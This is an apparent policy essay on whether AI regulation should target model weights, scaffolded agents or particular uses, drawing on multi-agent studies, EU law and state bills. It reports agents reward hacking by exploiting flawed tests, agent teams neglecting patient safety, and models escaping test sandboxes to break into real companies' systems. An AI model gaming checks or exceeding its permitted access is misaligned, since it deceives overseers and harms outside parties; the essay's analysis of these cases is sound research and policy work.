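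Teams of agents performed between 80.8 per cent better and 70 per cent worse than the single agent. Teams with a central coordinator did best on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent at planning a sequence of dependent steps, because each agent had to use part of its budget on messages and no agent saw the whole problem. Errors multiplied about 17 times in teams whose members worked independently, compared with about 4 times in teams where a coordinator reviewed the work.

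A model also seems to need to be reasonably good to benefit from added agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to benefit. Stronger models still see diminishing returns as a team grows, though *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixing different agents delays this. So lawmakers can't use the number of agents as a measure of danger the way they use training compute.

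### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

There is some evidence that better models need less help from scaffolds, in which case the problem would fade with time. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a benchmark. On GAIA's easier questions, with the faulty runs removed, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, and 3 for Opus 4.7.

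On the harder questions, the same three gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, but rejected the prediction after seeing the results. AISI's results are also evidence against it, because newer models gained more from a large token budget than older ones did.

A plausible reading is that the gains from scaffolding shrink on tasks a model can nearly always do and reappear on tasks at the edge of its ability. A strong model can look up a fact without an elaborate scaffold but may need one to organize a week's work. This is a problem for a rule based on weights alone, because the harms that frontier laws are meant to prevent mostly involve long, difficult tasks.

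### How much of the ceiling the weights set

Someone who favours regulating weights can accept all this and still argue that the most a system can do depends mainly on the model's weights, because a scaffold can organise a model's work but can't make a weak model strong.

When models are far apart in capability, the evidence suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, under the same plan-then-act scaffold, Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent. Haiku scored about 46 per cent with its best scaffold, while GPT-5.5 scored about 81 per cent with its worst. AISI also reports that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. Better scaffolds may have contributed to that rise, but none of the scaffold comparisons above shows anything close to an eightfold improvement.

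The reply is weaker for models of similar strength. In AISI's cyber tests, the recent model with 50 million tokens had a time horizon of 4 hours, twice that of the current frontier model with 2.5 million. The newer model does better when both have the same token budget, but an attacker can use more tokens than an evaluator does.

Two analyses of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models under more than one scaffold, tried to separate the contributions of models and scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. Controlling for price probably favours scaffolds, because stronger models tend to cost more and the price term would absorb part of their advantage. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a different method and found that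 neither clearly contributed more overall. On individual tasks, they estimated an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds caused more variation than models.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliable the rankings were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because a different scaffold might have put the models in a different order. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, so a regulator can't make up for testing too few scaffolds by adding more tasks.

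The weights therefore matter most in determining whether a model is near a dangerous level of ability. But a legal threshold creates borderline cases, and when a model is just below the dangerous level, the scaffold and the budget can determine whether it crosses.

### When a team behaves worse than its members

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the presence of other agents can change a model's conduct even more than scaffolding changes its ability.

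*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that the test was faulty.

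When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they worked in teams, the rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. Lone agents also cheated more often when a single sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted; 30 of 68 did so.

Detecting cheating gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 per cent.

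Permission may explain only part of this, because the teammate's code also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The experiments used one kind of task, usually with a cheat that Vaid had planted. On a second problem, every agent in the large networks followed the rule. The weights also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing that model alone and in a team would have given the same result, but an evaluator would have had to run both tests to know that.

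Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied negligence rather than cheating. They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had put first.

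With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not consistently grow with model capability, however. On a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither the single agent's score nor the team's score on one task predicted how the team would do on the other.

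Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that the gap arose because each programmer kept to its own part, a problem familiar from human organisations. Teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients and, if they noticed, less likely to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the recommender results less well.

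Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file. This closed or nearly closed the gap for most models without changing any weights. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and users usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks. But the results mean that a customer can undo some of a developer's training for good behavior by dividing up the work.

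### What a test of the weights can establish

A test of the bare model gives a lower bound on its ability, because someone may later get more out of the same weights. Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that evaluators should therefore use the best techniques available, and that developers should leave a safety buffer by tightening protections before a model reaches the level of ability that worries them. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded one time in ten.

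Testing with the best scaffold of the day raises the bound, but the result goes out of date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) builds on the 2023 estimates and treats improvements after pretraining as raising the growth of effective training compute from about tenfold to about thirtyfold a year, which implies that they add a threefold gain each year. If that gain held for a fixed set of weights, a two-year-old test would understate the model's effective compute by a factor of nine. Nobody knows whether it does. Some of the improvements involve further training, and Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to tell how fast scaffolds have improved. A regulator would do better to set an expiry date for each test than to rely on a fixed buffer.

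AISI recommends reporting how a score changes as the token limit rises, because a score that is still climbing when the test stops is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do. In a July 2026 note, METR accepts a plain score when extra spending makes little difference, but asks for a measure that includes spending when the difference is large.

Testing one agent alone sets no limit on how much better or worse the same model might behave in a team. The same weights can behave much worse beside a teammate who cheats, and improve again once another agent posts a warning or takes charge of safety. Evaluators can at least try several arrangements, including ones in which agents see each other's graded work, as Vaid recommends. A developer can do this for the teams it sells, but not for every team its customers will assemble with instructions, records and other companies' models that it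 has never seen.

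## Scaffolded agents as the regulated unit

No developer can test its weights in every agent customers will build from them. Lawmakers could instead attach duties to the finished agent, but they would need to define "agent" in law and have some way to tell where one agent ends and the next begins.

### Four hard cases for a definition

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can take fairly general instructions, plan how to carry them out, and use tools that affect the world, for example to send an email or make a contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that an agent works towards complex goals over time with limited human oversight. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary AI tools by who starts each action. A tool acts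 when a user prompts it, while an agent watching a customer's account may decide by itself to send the customer an offer.

A chatbot with web search plans its own searches, but it only reads pages and returns an answer, so it has little effect outside the conversation. If its owner also lets it send email, it becomes an agent under Hadfield's definition. That one permission can decide whether the law applies, even though the weights and nearly all of the scaffold stay the same.

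A coding agent that works alone for a day may install new tools, rewrite its notes on how to work and start several helpers, so an assessment that was accurate in the morning may no longer describe it by evening. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) treats such drift as a separate problem, because EU law distinguishes behaviour that adapts as expected from a "substantial modification" of the system.

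Copied agents are harder to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection in *How to Count AIs*. They ask whether this is one agent, because the copies start out identical, or 18, because each has its own task and memory. The sensible answer depends on the duty being applied. An investigator reading logs needs to know which copy did what, so each needs its own label. A spending limit has to cover all the copies together, because a thousand copies with a limit of $1,000 each could spend $1 million. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes projects that would give one identifier to the agent as a software package and another to each running instance, which would allow both kinds of count.

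In the same story, the copies consult another company's model, a cluster of cheap open-weight agents and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The cheap agents no longer exist, the remaining assistants all say they followed the user's settings, and nobody admits to owning the agent that approved the connection. No company sold or tested the whole assembly, so a regulator looking for its maker would find several suppliers or a confused user who had only tapped "Yes".

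Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates the agents themselves into units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did wrong. A safety law can accomplish much with thin identity alone, because its duties fall on people and companies.

### Actions, permissions and stop controls

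A model that knows how to empty a bank account can't do so until software gives it access to one. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and the environment it works in. None of these is settled when training ends. The same weights can also be more capable, or behave worse, in a different scaffold or team of agents, so a rule about weights alone would treat systems with different risks the same way.

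Most of the practical controls are in the agent too. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes orchestration, the software that runs an agent's work, as bringing together identities, memory, tool permissions, approvals and logs. A company can withdraw an agent's access to payments, read its log after an accident or stop it halfway through a task, none of which it can do to a weights file.

*Beyond Task Success* also warns that people often mistake this layer for the whole safety system. The layer can enforce only rules that software can check using the information available at the time. It can block any payment above $500, say, but it may be unable to detect that an ordinary order for chemicals is part of a larger plan.

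Some of the risk lies outside the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, at a loss. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing the complete agent in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted how it behaved at the Journal.

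### Overseeing the orchestration layer

When several agents share a job, an orchestrator, often itself a language model, coordinates them. It breaks a large request into tasks, assigns each to a specialised agent, and passes files and findings between agents. It may also have one agent review another's work, or pause for a person's approval when the stakes are high. Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift to this layer because agents that interact can go wrong in new ways. An orchestrator directing many agents can also spread a mistake much further than one specialised agent could.

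One option is to create a new category in EU law, the "GPAI (general-purpose AI) agent", for agents that many other products build on. The company that assembled such an agent would have to identify and reduce its risks. Its duties would cover how safely the agent uses tools, the limits of its autonomy and what a long chain of actions might lead to. Having that company do this work once would be cheaper than having every customer repeat it.

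One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. A single error could damage a vast number of machines. Yet none of the EU's high-risk categories covers this use, and any duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer, not on the company that assembled the agent. If the agent runs on a small model below the EU's compute thresholds, even the developer may have few or no duties.

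Hacker and Holweg also present the argument against a new category, which is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the law already covers, and the agent only passes it on. This is roughly right about capability, since no scaffold makes a weak model strong, but wrong about what the agent can access. No test of the model would reveal that an agent has permission to install software on millions of laptops, because that permission is not a property of the model.

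However, the proposal lacks a measure for scaffolds comparable to training compute, which regulators can check. Legislators would have to decide when an agent is general and widespread enough to be covered, perhaps based on its number of users or the permissions it usually receives.

### Registering and identifying agents

Hadfield would have legislatures require agents to register and carry a public, durable and traceable identity. One reason is that someone cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue and where to send the papers. Company registers already provide this information for corporations. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, much as a bank must check that a business exists when opening an account for it. The registration authority could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules. Law-abiding businesses would then stop dealing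 with the agent, which would work as an off-switch even if the authority had no access to the software.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop held that August. Before an agent rents AI chips, for example, its owner registers it with a third-party registry, which issues a code that works like a car's licence plate. The agent shows the code to the chip company. The code does not reveal the owner, but the company can ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as the models inside it, the tests they have passed, the person or company it acts for and what that party has authorised. If the agent later causes harm, the registry or a neutral holder of the data can disclose the owner through due process of law.

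This version needs no new legislation because checking is optional. But a seller who wants the sale has little reason to turn away an anonymous agent, and Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient. Hadfield and colleagues do want stricter requirements for riskier acts, including opening a bank account, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A legal duty to check would make sense for those acts, and it would resemble the screening of DNA orders.

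Copying complicates registration as well. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can track an agent's ancestry as it splits, copies itself or merges with others, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Revoking an agent's registration would have to cover its copies too, and probably its owner, who could otherwise quickly register a replacement.

Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law to propose three tiers of registration, with limited liability as an incentive for owners to register. Courts could remove that protection in cases of abuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, while the standard tier also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is.

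Arbel and colleagues go furthest, proposing an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited powers to other AIs, and no act binds the company without the certificate. This ties every official act to a human owner. They also hope that AI managers will guard the company's money and computing power by sharing control only with AIs that have the same goals, and that badly run A-corps will go bankrupt. The surviving companies would then behave like single agents that respond to fines.

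That last step is a prediction about how future AIs will respond to incentives, and an A-corp could do serious damage before going bankrupt. Hadfield and colleagues add that people might use such entities to escape liability, and that existing law on negligence, property and corporations may be enough. Even so, Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies of this kind, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

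Governments have started with simpler measures. According to the Singapore Consensus, the Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Singapore's cybersecurity agency tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, give them short-lived credentials, and stop one agent passing its privileges to another without explicit authorisation. The United States began a standards initiative for agents in 2026.

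### Duties that rise with autonomy or access

A law could also scale its duties to what an agent may do alone. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system for contracts, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. An agent might, for example, reorder printer paper freely but need a person's approval to sign a lease.

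Autonomy is an unreliable basis for a legal duty. Many products let the user switch approvals on or off, so the same agent can change category whenever the user changes a setting. A company could also employ someone to click "approve" several hundred times an hour, so that a human is formally involved in every decision but exercises little judgement.

Access is easier to check, because the systems that grant it can keep records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the conclusions it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A regulator could attach stricter duties to specific permissions, such as moving money or changing software on other people's computers. Those duties would cover the agent that updates laptops but not the chatbot with web search. This approach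 would work less well for general permissions. A terminal and an internet connection are enough for both ordinary programming and a cyberattack, so a rule based on access to them would cover nearly every coding agent.

### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The EU passed its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and the Act has no separate category for them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are "AI systems" under the Act. That term covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as employment, education or the administration of justice.

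The same technology can therefore fall into different categories. In Hacker and Holweg's examples, an agent that manages job applications could be high-risk, while one that books restaurant tables would usually have only transparency obligations. An agent that manipulated people through subliminal techniques could be illegal.

General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. Hacker and Holweg argue that an agent is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose. They reason that the rule making a customer the legal provider of a general-purpose system when the customer puts it to a high-risk use would be pointless if every such system were already high-risk. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 are stricter, treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the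 relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Under the draft, the rule about customers still has some purpose, since a customer could use an agent for hiring even after its provider had properly excluded that use. The draft also gives providers a fairly easy way to avoid the high-risk duties, although a provider that excluded hiring everywhere could no longer advertise to recruiters. In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

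For an agent that is high-risk, the Act divides responsibility by role. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent made by a software firm, which runs on another company's model and searches a third company's database of CVs:

| Party | Role under the Act | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Model provider | The agent's tools and the employer's instructions |
| Software firm | System provider | How the model was trained, and how each employer uses the agent |
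| Employer | Deployer | Why the model ranks candidates as it does |
| Database company | Usually neither kind of provider | What the agent does with the search results |

If the agent wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the cause might be the model, the scaffold, the database or the employer's wording. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no party has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. Providers must report a serious incident only where they can establish a causal link to their system or model, which is hard when an agent has three suppliers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from companies like the database supplier.

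The gap widens if the software firm sold a general-purpose agent and the employer repurposed it for recruitment. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on duties about training data it has never seen. The amended Act requires the software firm to provide documents, information about known flaws and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the agent should not be adapted for high-risk use. Hacker and Holweg note that legislators removed model companies from this duty during negotiations, although those companies hold the training data.

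The rules on human oversight are hard to apply to agents for a different reason. The provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can monitor it, override it and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar means. But an agent that has already sent 500 rejection letters has no safe state to return to. The deployer is the party closest to the agent's actions, yet it has some of the lightest duties. It must appoint competent supervisors, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to put in place the more complex oversight measures that the provider has specified.

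The eight areas also have little to do with the catastrophic harms that frontier laws address. An agent's skill at breaking into computers does not make it high-risk under the Act, which covers that danger in its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

Some experts would rather not have special rules for agents. CIPL's *Simplification Project AI Act Workshop Report* (2026) uses the debate about agents to argue that the Act should stay technology-neutral. Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications agree that existing law already applies to agents. That is a fair point about fraud and negligence, which are unlawful whatever software a company uses. But existing law helps a victim only if someone can identify who ran the agent.

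### How a builder could avoid the rules

The builder of an agent may only have to rearrange some software to fall outside a rule that covers agents, whereas a developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train a weaker model.

A scaffold is ordinary code that builders can change every week, and many scaffolds are open source, so anyone can copy and alter them. Assessors would never keep up if every change required a new assessment, but with no reassessment, the agent in use would soon differ from the one in the regulator's files. A reasonable compromise would require a new assessment when an agent gains a tool or a permission, but not for most edits to its prompts.

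Developers can also move some of the scaffold's functions into the weights. They already train models to use search engines and calculators, and a model that plans in its own reasoning needs no separate planning module. A law that defined agents by such modules would miss that model. But some software still has to carry the model's output to the bank or the mail server, however capable the weights are.

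Builders could also avoid the obligations by splitting an agent into several smaller ones. Hacker and Holweg explain that builders already favour small, specialised agents because they cost less to build and are easier to reuse. One agent could read customer records, another could write messages and a third could send them, and each permission would look harmless on its own. Regulators would have to add up the permissions of agents that work together, as banks add up split payments, even when different companies supply the agents.

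Users can also assemble agents themselves from an open-weight model, a free scaffold and a few tools. A law could name the user as the provider. A hospital or a bank would comply with it, but a criminal would not, and there might be no other company in the chain with a duty to notice.

### Permissions, identity and platforms

These forms of evasion all change how the agent is built. A law could instead regulate the outside resources the agent uses, such as payment accounts and computers, because an agent with a new scaffold still needs them.

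Regulating permissions would put duties on whoever grants an agent access. A bank might have to limit agents' payments, and a software company might have to require a person's approval before an agent installed anything on customers' machines. These duties would apply whether the agent's planning took place in its scaffold or its weights. But they would cover only access that somebody grants. In Arbel and colleagues' story, the agents got onto the contractor's network by entering default credentials, which no rule about granting permission would have prevented.

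An identity requirement would help after an incident only if businesses can recognise an agent, and often they can't. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity. The paper recommends that companies stop running agents through shared accounts or permanently under an employee's identity. To catch agents that pose as people, websites might have to make users prove they are human, which would inconvenience everyone and could expose private information.

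Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could also push agents rejected by businesses towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a transaction. They suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human has explicitly authorised them. That would put part of the safeguard back in the weights, where anyone who downloads an open model can remove it.

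Fewer companies host agents than people build them, and the hosts can see what the agents do. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), an analysis based on one such platform, proposes that every hosted agent have a tamper-proof action log and a way to refer problems to a human. Regulated industries could add stricter requirements. A platform could apply this baseline to any agent it hosts, including one that a user assembled from several suppliers, and to a thousand copies as easily as to one. It could not reach an agent running on somebody's own hardware. Requiring cloud companies to identify customers who run agents would cover part of that gap, because a large swarm of capable agents needs more computing power than most people own, so its operator would probably have to rent some.

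## Deployments and uses as the regulated unit

Many people think the law should start with what AI is used for, rather than with limits on an agent's actions, which a bank or cloud company can impose without knowing the agent's purpose. The same model can write a children's story for one customer and help another decide who gets a mortgage, and the risks have little in common. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use," an essay in IEEE Spectrum, takes this position.

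### Release, use and conduct

That slogan can mean three different things. A rule on release controls who may access a model and with which safeguards. A rule on use controls how people use AI in a particular setting, such as hiring, medicine or a power grid. A rule on conduct forbids a harmful act whatever tool the person used, as criminal law does with fraud and tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) does with carelessness.

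| Rule on | Who has the duty | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The company offering the model | Before and during access | Checking who applies for a version with fewer safeguards |
| Use | The organisation putting AI to work | Before and during the work | A physician's review of an AI's prescriptions |
| Conduct | Whoever commits the act | Mostly afterwards | Prosecution for fraud |

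Rules on conduct already exist, need no definition of AI, and place little burden on law-abiding people. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, points out that a murderer is guilty whatever weapon they used, and that lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers.

But these rules seldom apply to the company that made the tool. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of what people will do with it, just as a telephone maker can't foresee which crimes people will plan by phone.

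Rules on release can prevent harm as well as punish it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn away a customer, block a request or close an account. It can also tighten its safeguards if they turn out to be weak. These measures depend on the company keeping the weights to itself, so they don't work for open-weight models.

The case for rules on use is that harm depends on the setting, and it takes longer to explain.

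### Why the setting matters

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no single purpose that a regulator could judge it by. A law firm that uses it to draft documents risks invented facts and leaked client secrets, while a programmer who uses it risks insecure code. They describe rules that cover every application as broad in scope but shallow in substance, because such rules have to leave out whatever makes each application risky and can address little except technical facts such as training compute.

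They make a similar argument about testing. If a program predicts which borrowers will repay a loan, an evaluator can compare its predictions with loans whose outcome is already known, limit the test to the kind of applicant the bank sees, and expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no equivalent set of right answers. Specifying the use restores much of what the evaluator needs, because a regulator can test a loan adviser on loans even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

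Some regulators already know these settings. A medical regulator understands prescribing better than a new AI agency would, and an older law may already apply. An article on Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in healthcare but still governs how AI tools handle patient data. HIPAA also shows the limits of older laws, because it protects patient records but doesn't address whether the AI chose the right drug.

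Rules on use can also be harder to evade. EU law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered using recombinant DNA. Wang and colleagues recount that seed companies turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can also produce commercially useful traits. These crops may be at least as risky as those the law covers. A rule on the crop's effects would have covered both methods. Similarly, an employer can't avoid a rule on hiring decisions by switching from a frontier model to a small one or a spreadsheet.

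Wang and colleagues would, however, allow rules tied to the technology itself if three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Their example is catastrophic harm, such as from AI-assisted biological weapons, where rules on use may come too late. They compare this with nuclear power, where the law controls the materials and the facilities. Frontier AI laws mostly address catastrophic harms, so the most careful argument for regulating use still allows for regulating models where legislators most want to.

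### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company says in its announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had split the previous version in much the same way in June.

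A hospital's security team and a criminal might ask in identical words how to break into the hospital's network. Fable's safeguards are meant to stop the criminal but may also stop the security team, which can apply for access to Mythos and identify itself. No setting inside the weights could distinguish the two requesters, because the distinction depends on facts about the customer.

A law on weights would impose the same duties on both products. It would either hold Fable to precautions that only Mythos needs or allow Mythos to be released on terms suited to Fable. A law on releases could set different duties for each. For Fable, the developer might have to show that outside experts had tried to defeat the safeguards and report how often they succeeded. For Mythos, it might have to verify each applicant, record who has access and revoke access after misuse. Under the DNA screening rules,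 suppliers similarly check the customer as well as the sequence.

Some evidence suggests that such safeguards make a large difference. Anthropic examined three incidents, described below, in which its models broke into real computer systems while running without the usual filters, and found that the filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The company was testing its own product on cases it already knew about, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test on new cases. Still, one of the three models was Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, so the filters would have changed the outcome without any retraining.

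The drawback of regulating releases is that they can change overnight. A customer who bypasses Fable's filters has something close to Mythos without applying for it, and the developer can loosen the filters without telling anyone. A duty to assess a release would have to apply again whenever access widened or safeguards weakened, possibly several times a month.

### A rule that loosens with experience

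A pilot scheme in Utah is a good example of a rule on use. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

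A little arithmetic shows how much the stages can establish. If a system makes serious mistakes with a probability p for each patient, the chance that it treats n patients without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.05

Even if the first 100 patients have no serious problems, the true error rate could be about 3 per cent. After 500 such patients, it could still be about 0.6 per cent. That risk is probably acceptable for an acne cream, since a bad reaction is usually visible and the patient can stop using it. The physicians' experience gives the state better information than any test it could have run before the pilot.

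The method works because mistakes are small, frequent enough to count and easy to reverse. It would be useless for an AI that might help someone cause an epidemic, because nobody could accept one failure in 170, or wait for failures to happen in order to measure their rate.

The results also apply only to the system that produced them. If a company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the record would describe a product that no longer existed. A staged rule therefore needs a provision on when a change of model restarts the count, so even a rule about use has to take the weights into account.

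### Texas and the cost of regulating uses

The state could carefully consider a single condition such as acne, but problems arise when legislators try to regulate many uses at once. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the view that rules on use may sound friendlier to business but often end up covering far more of it.

The main example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI systems to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and education, or to opportunities such as jobs. It covered both specialised software and general-purpose models. Legislators in at least a dozen states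 proposed bills with the same basic framework.

The definition of a decision caused most of the difficulty, because it included the small choices that lead up to the final one. A social media advertisement for a job might therefore have needed an impact assessment, since an algorithm decides who sees it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could have been true of an employer who used a chatbot to help draft the job description. Neither step is much like a machine rejecting an applicant. The advertiser in their example is a small business, even though they say the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

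Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier of AI development, while a law like the Texas bill would apply to employers, banks, insurers, hospitals and schools throughout a state. Many of these would have to answer technical questions about their software that AI researchers would find hard. Some might give up on AI, and others might let only senior managers decide how to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think restricting those decisions to senior managers would be a real loss, because the economic gains from a general-purpose technology come largely from many people trying things out.

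A law could answer this objection by covering only the final decision, in a few named fields, when the consequences for a person are serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this approach. They say that assessments could be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer that uses it to decide on health claims, and that some rules on use may be justified. The Utah pilot is even narrower. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is a very strong argument against the way House Bill 1709 was drafted, but a much weaker one against regulating uses in general.

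However, narrow rules cover only the uses that somebody has thought of. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called regulating a general-purpose model this way a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks, because nobody can list everything people will do with it (openparliament.ca). Legislators can accept this gap for loans and hiring, where they can add a rule after a problem appears, but not for harms they must prevent the first time.

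Some dangers don't depend on how an AI is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI that blackmails or defrauds its own user. It makes little sense to give that user a duty to manage the risk, because the user did not choose this behavior, probably can't detect it beforehand, and is the victim.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026 several developers learned that their models had attacked real organisations during safety tests. The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

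Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional one and reached a database of several hundred records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it before the site removed it about an hour later. A research prototype searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early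 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

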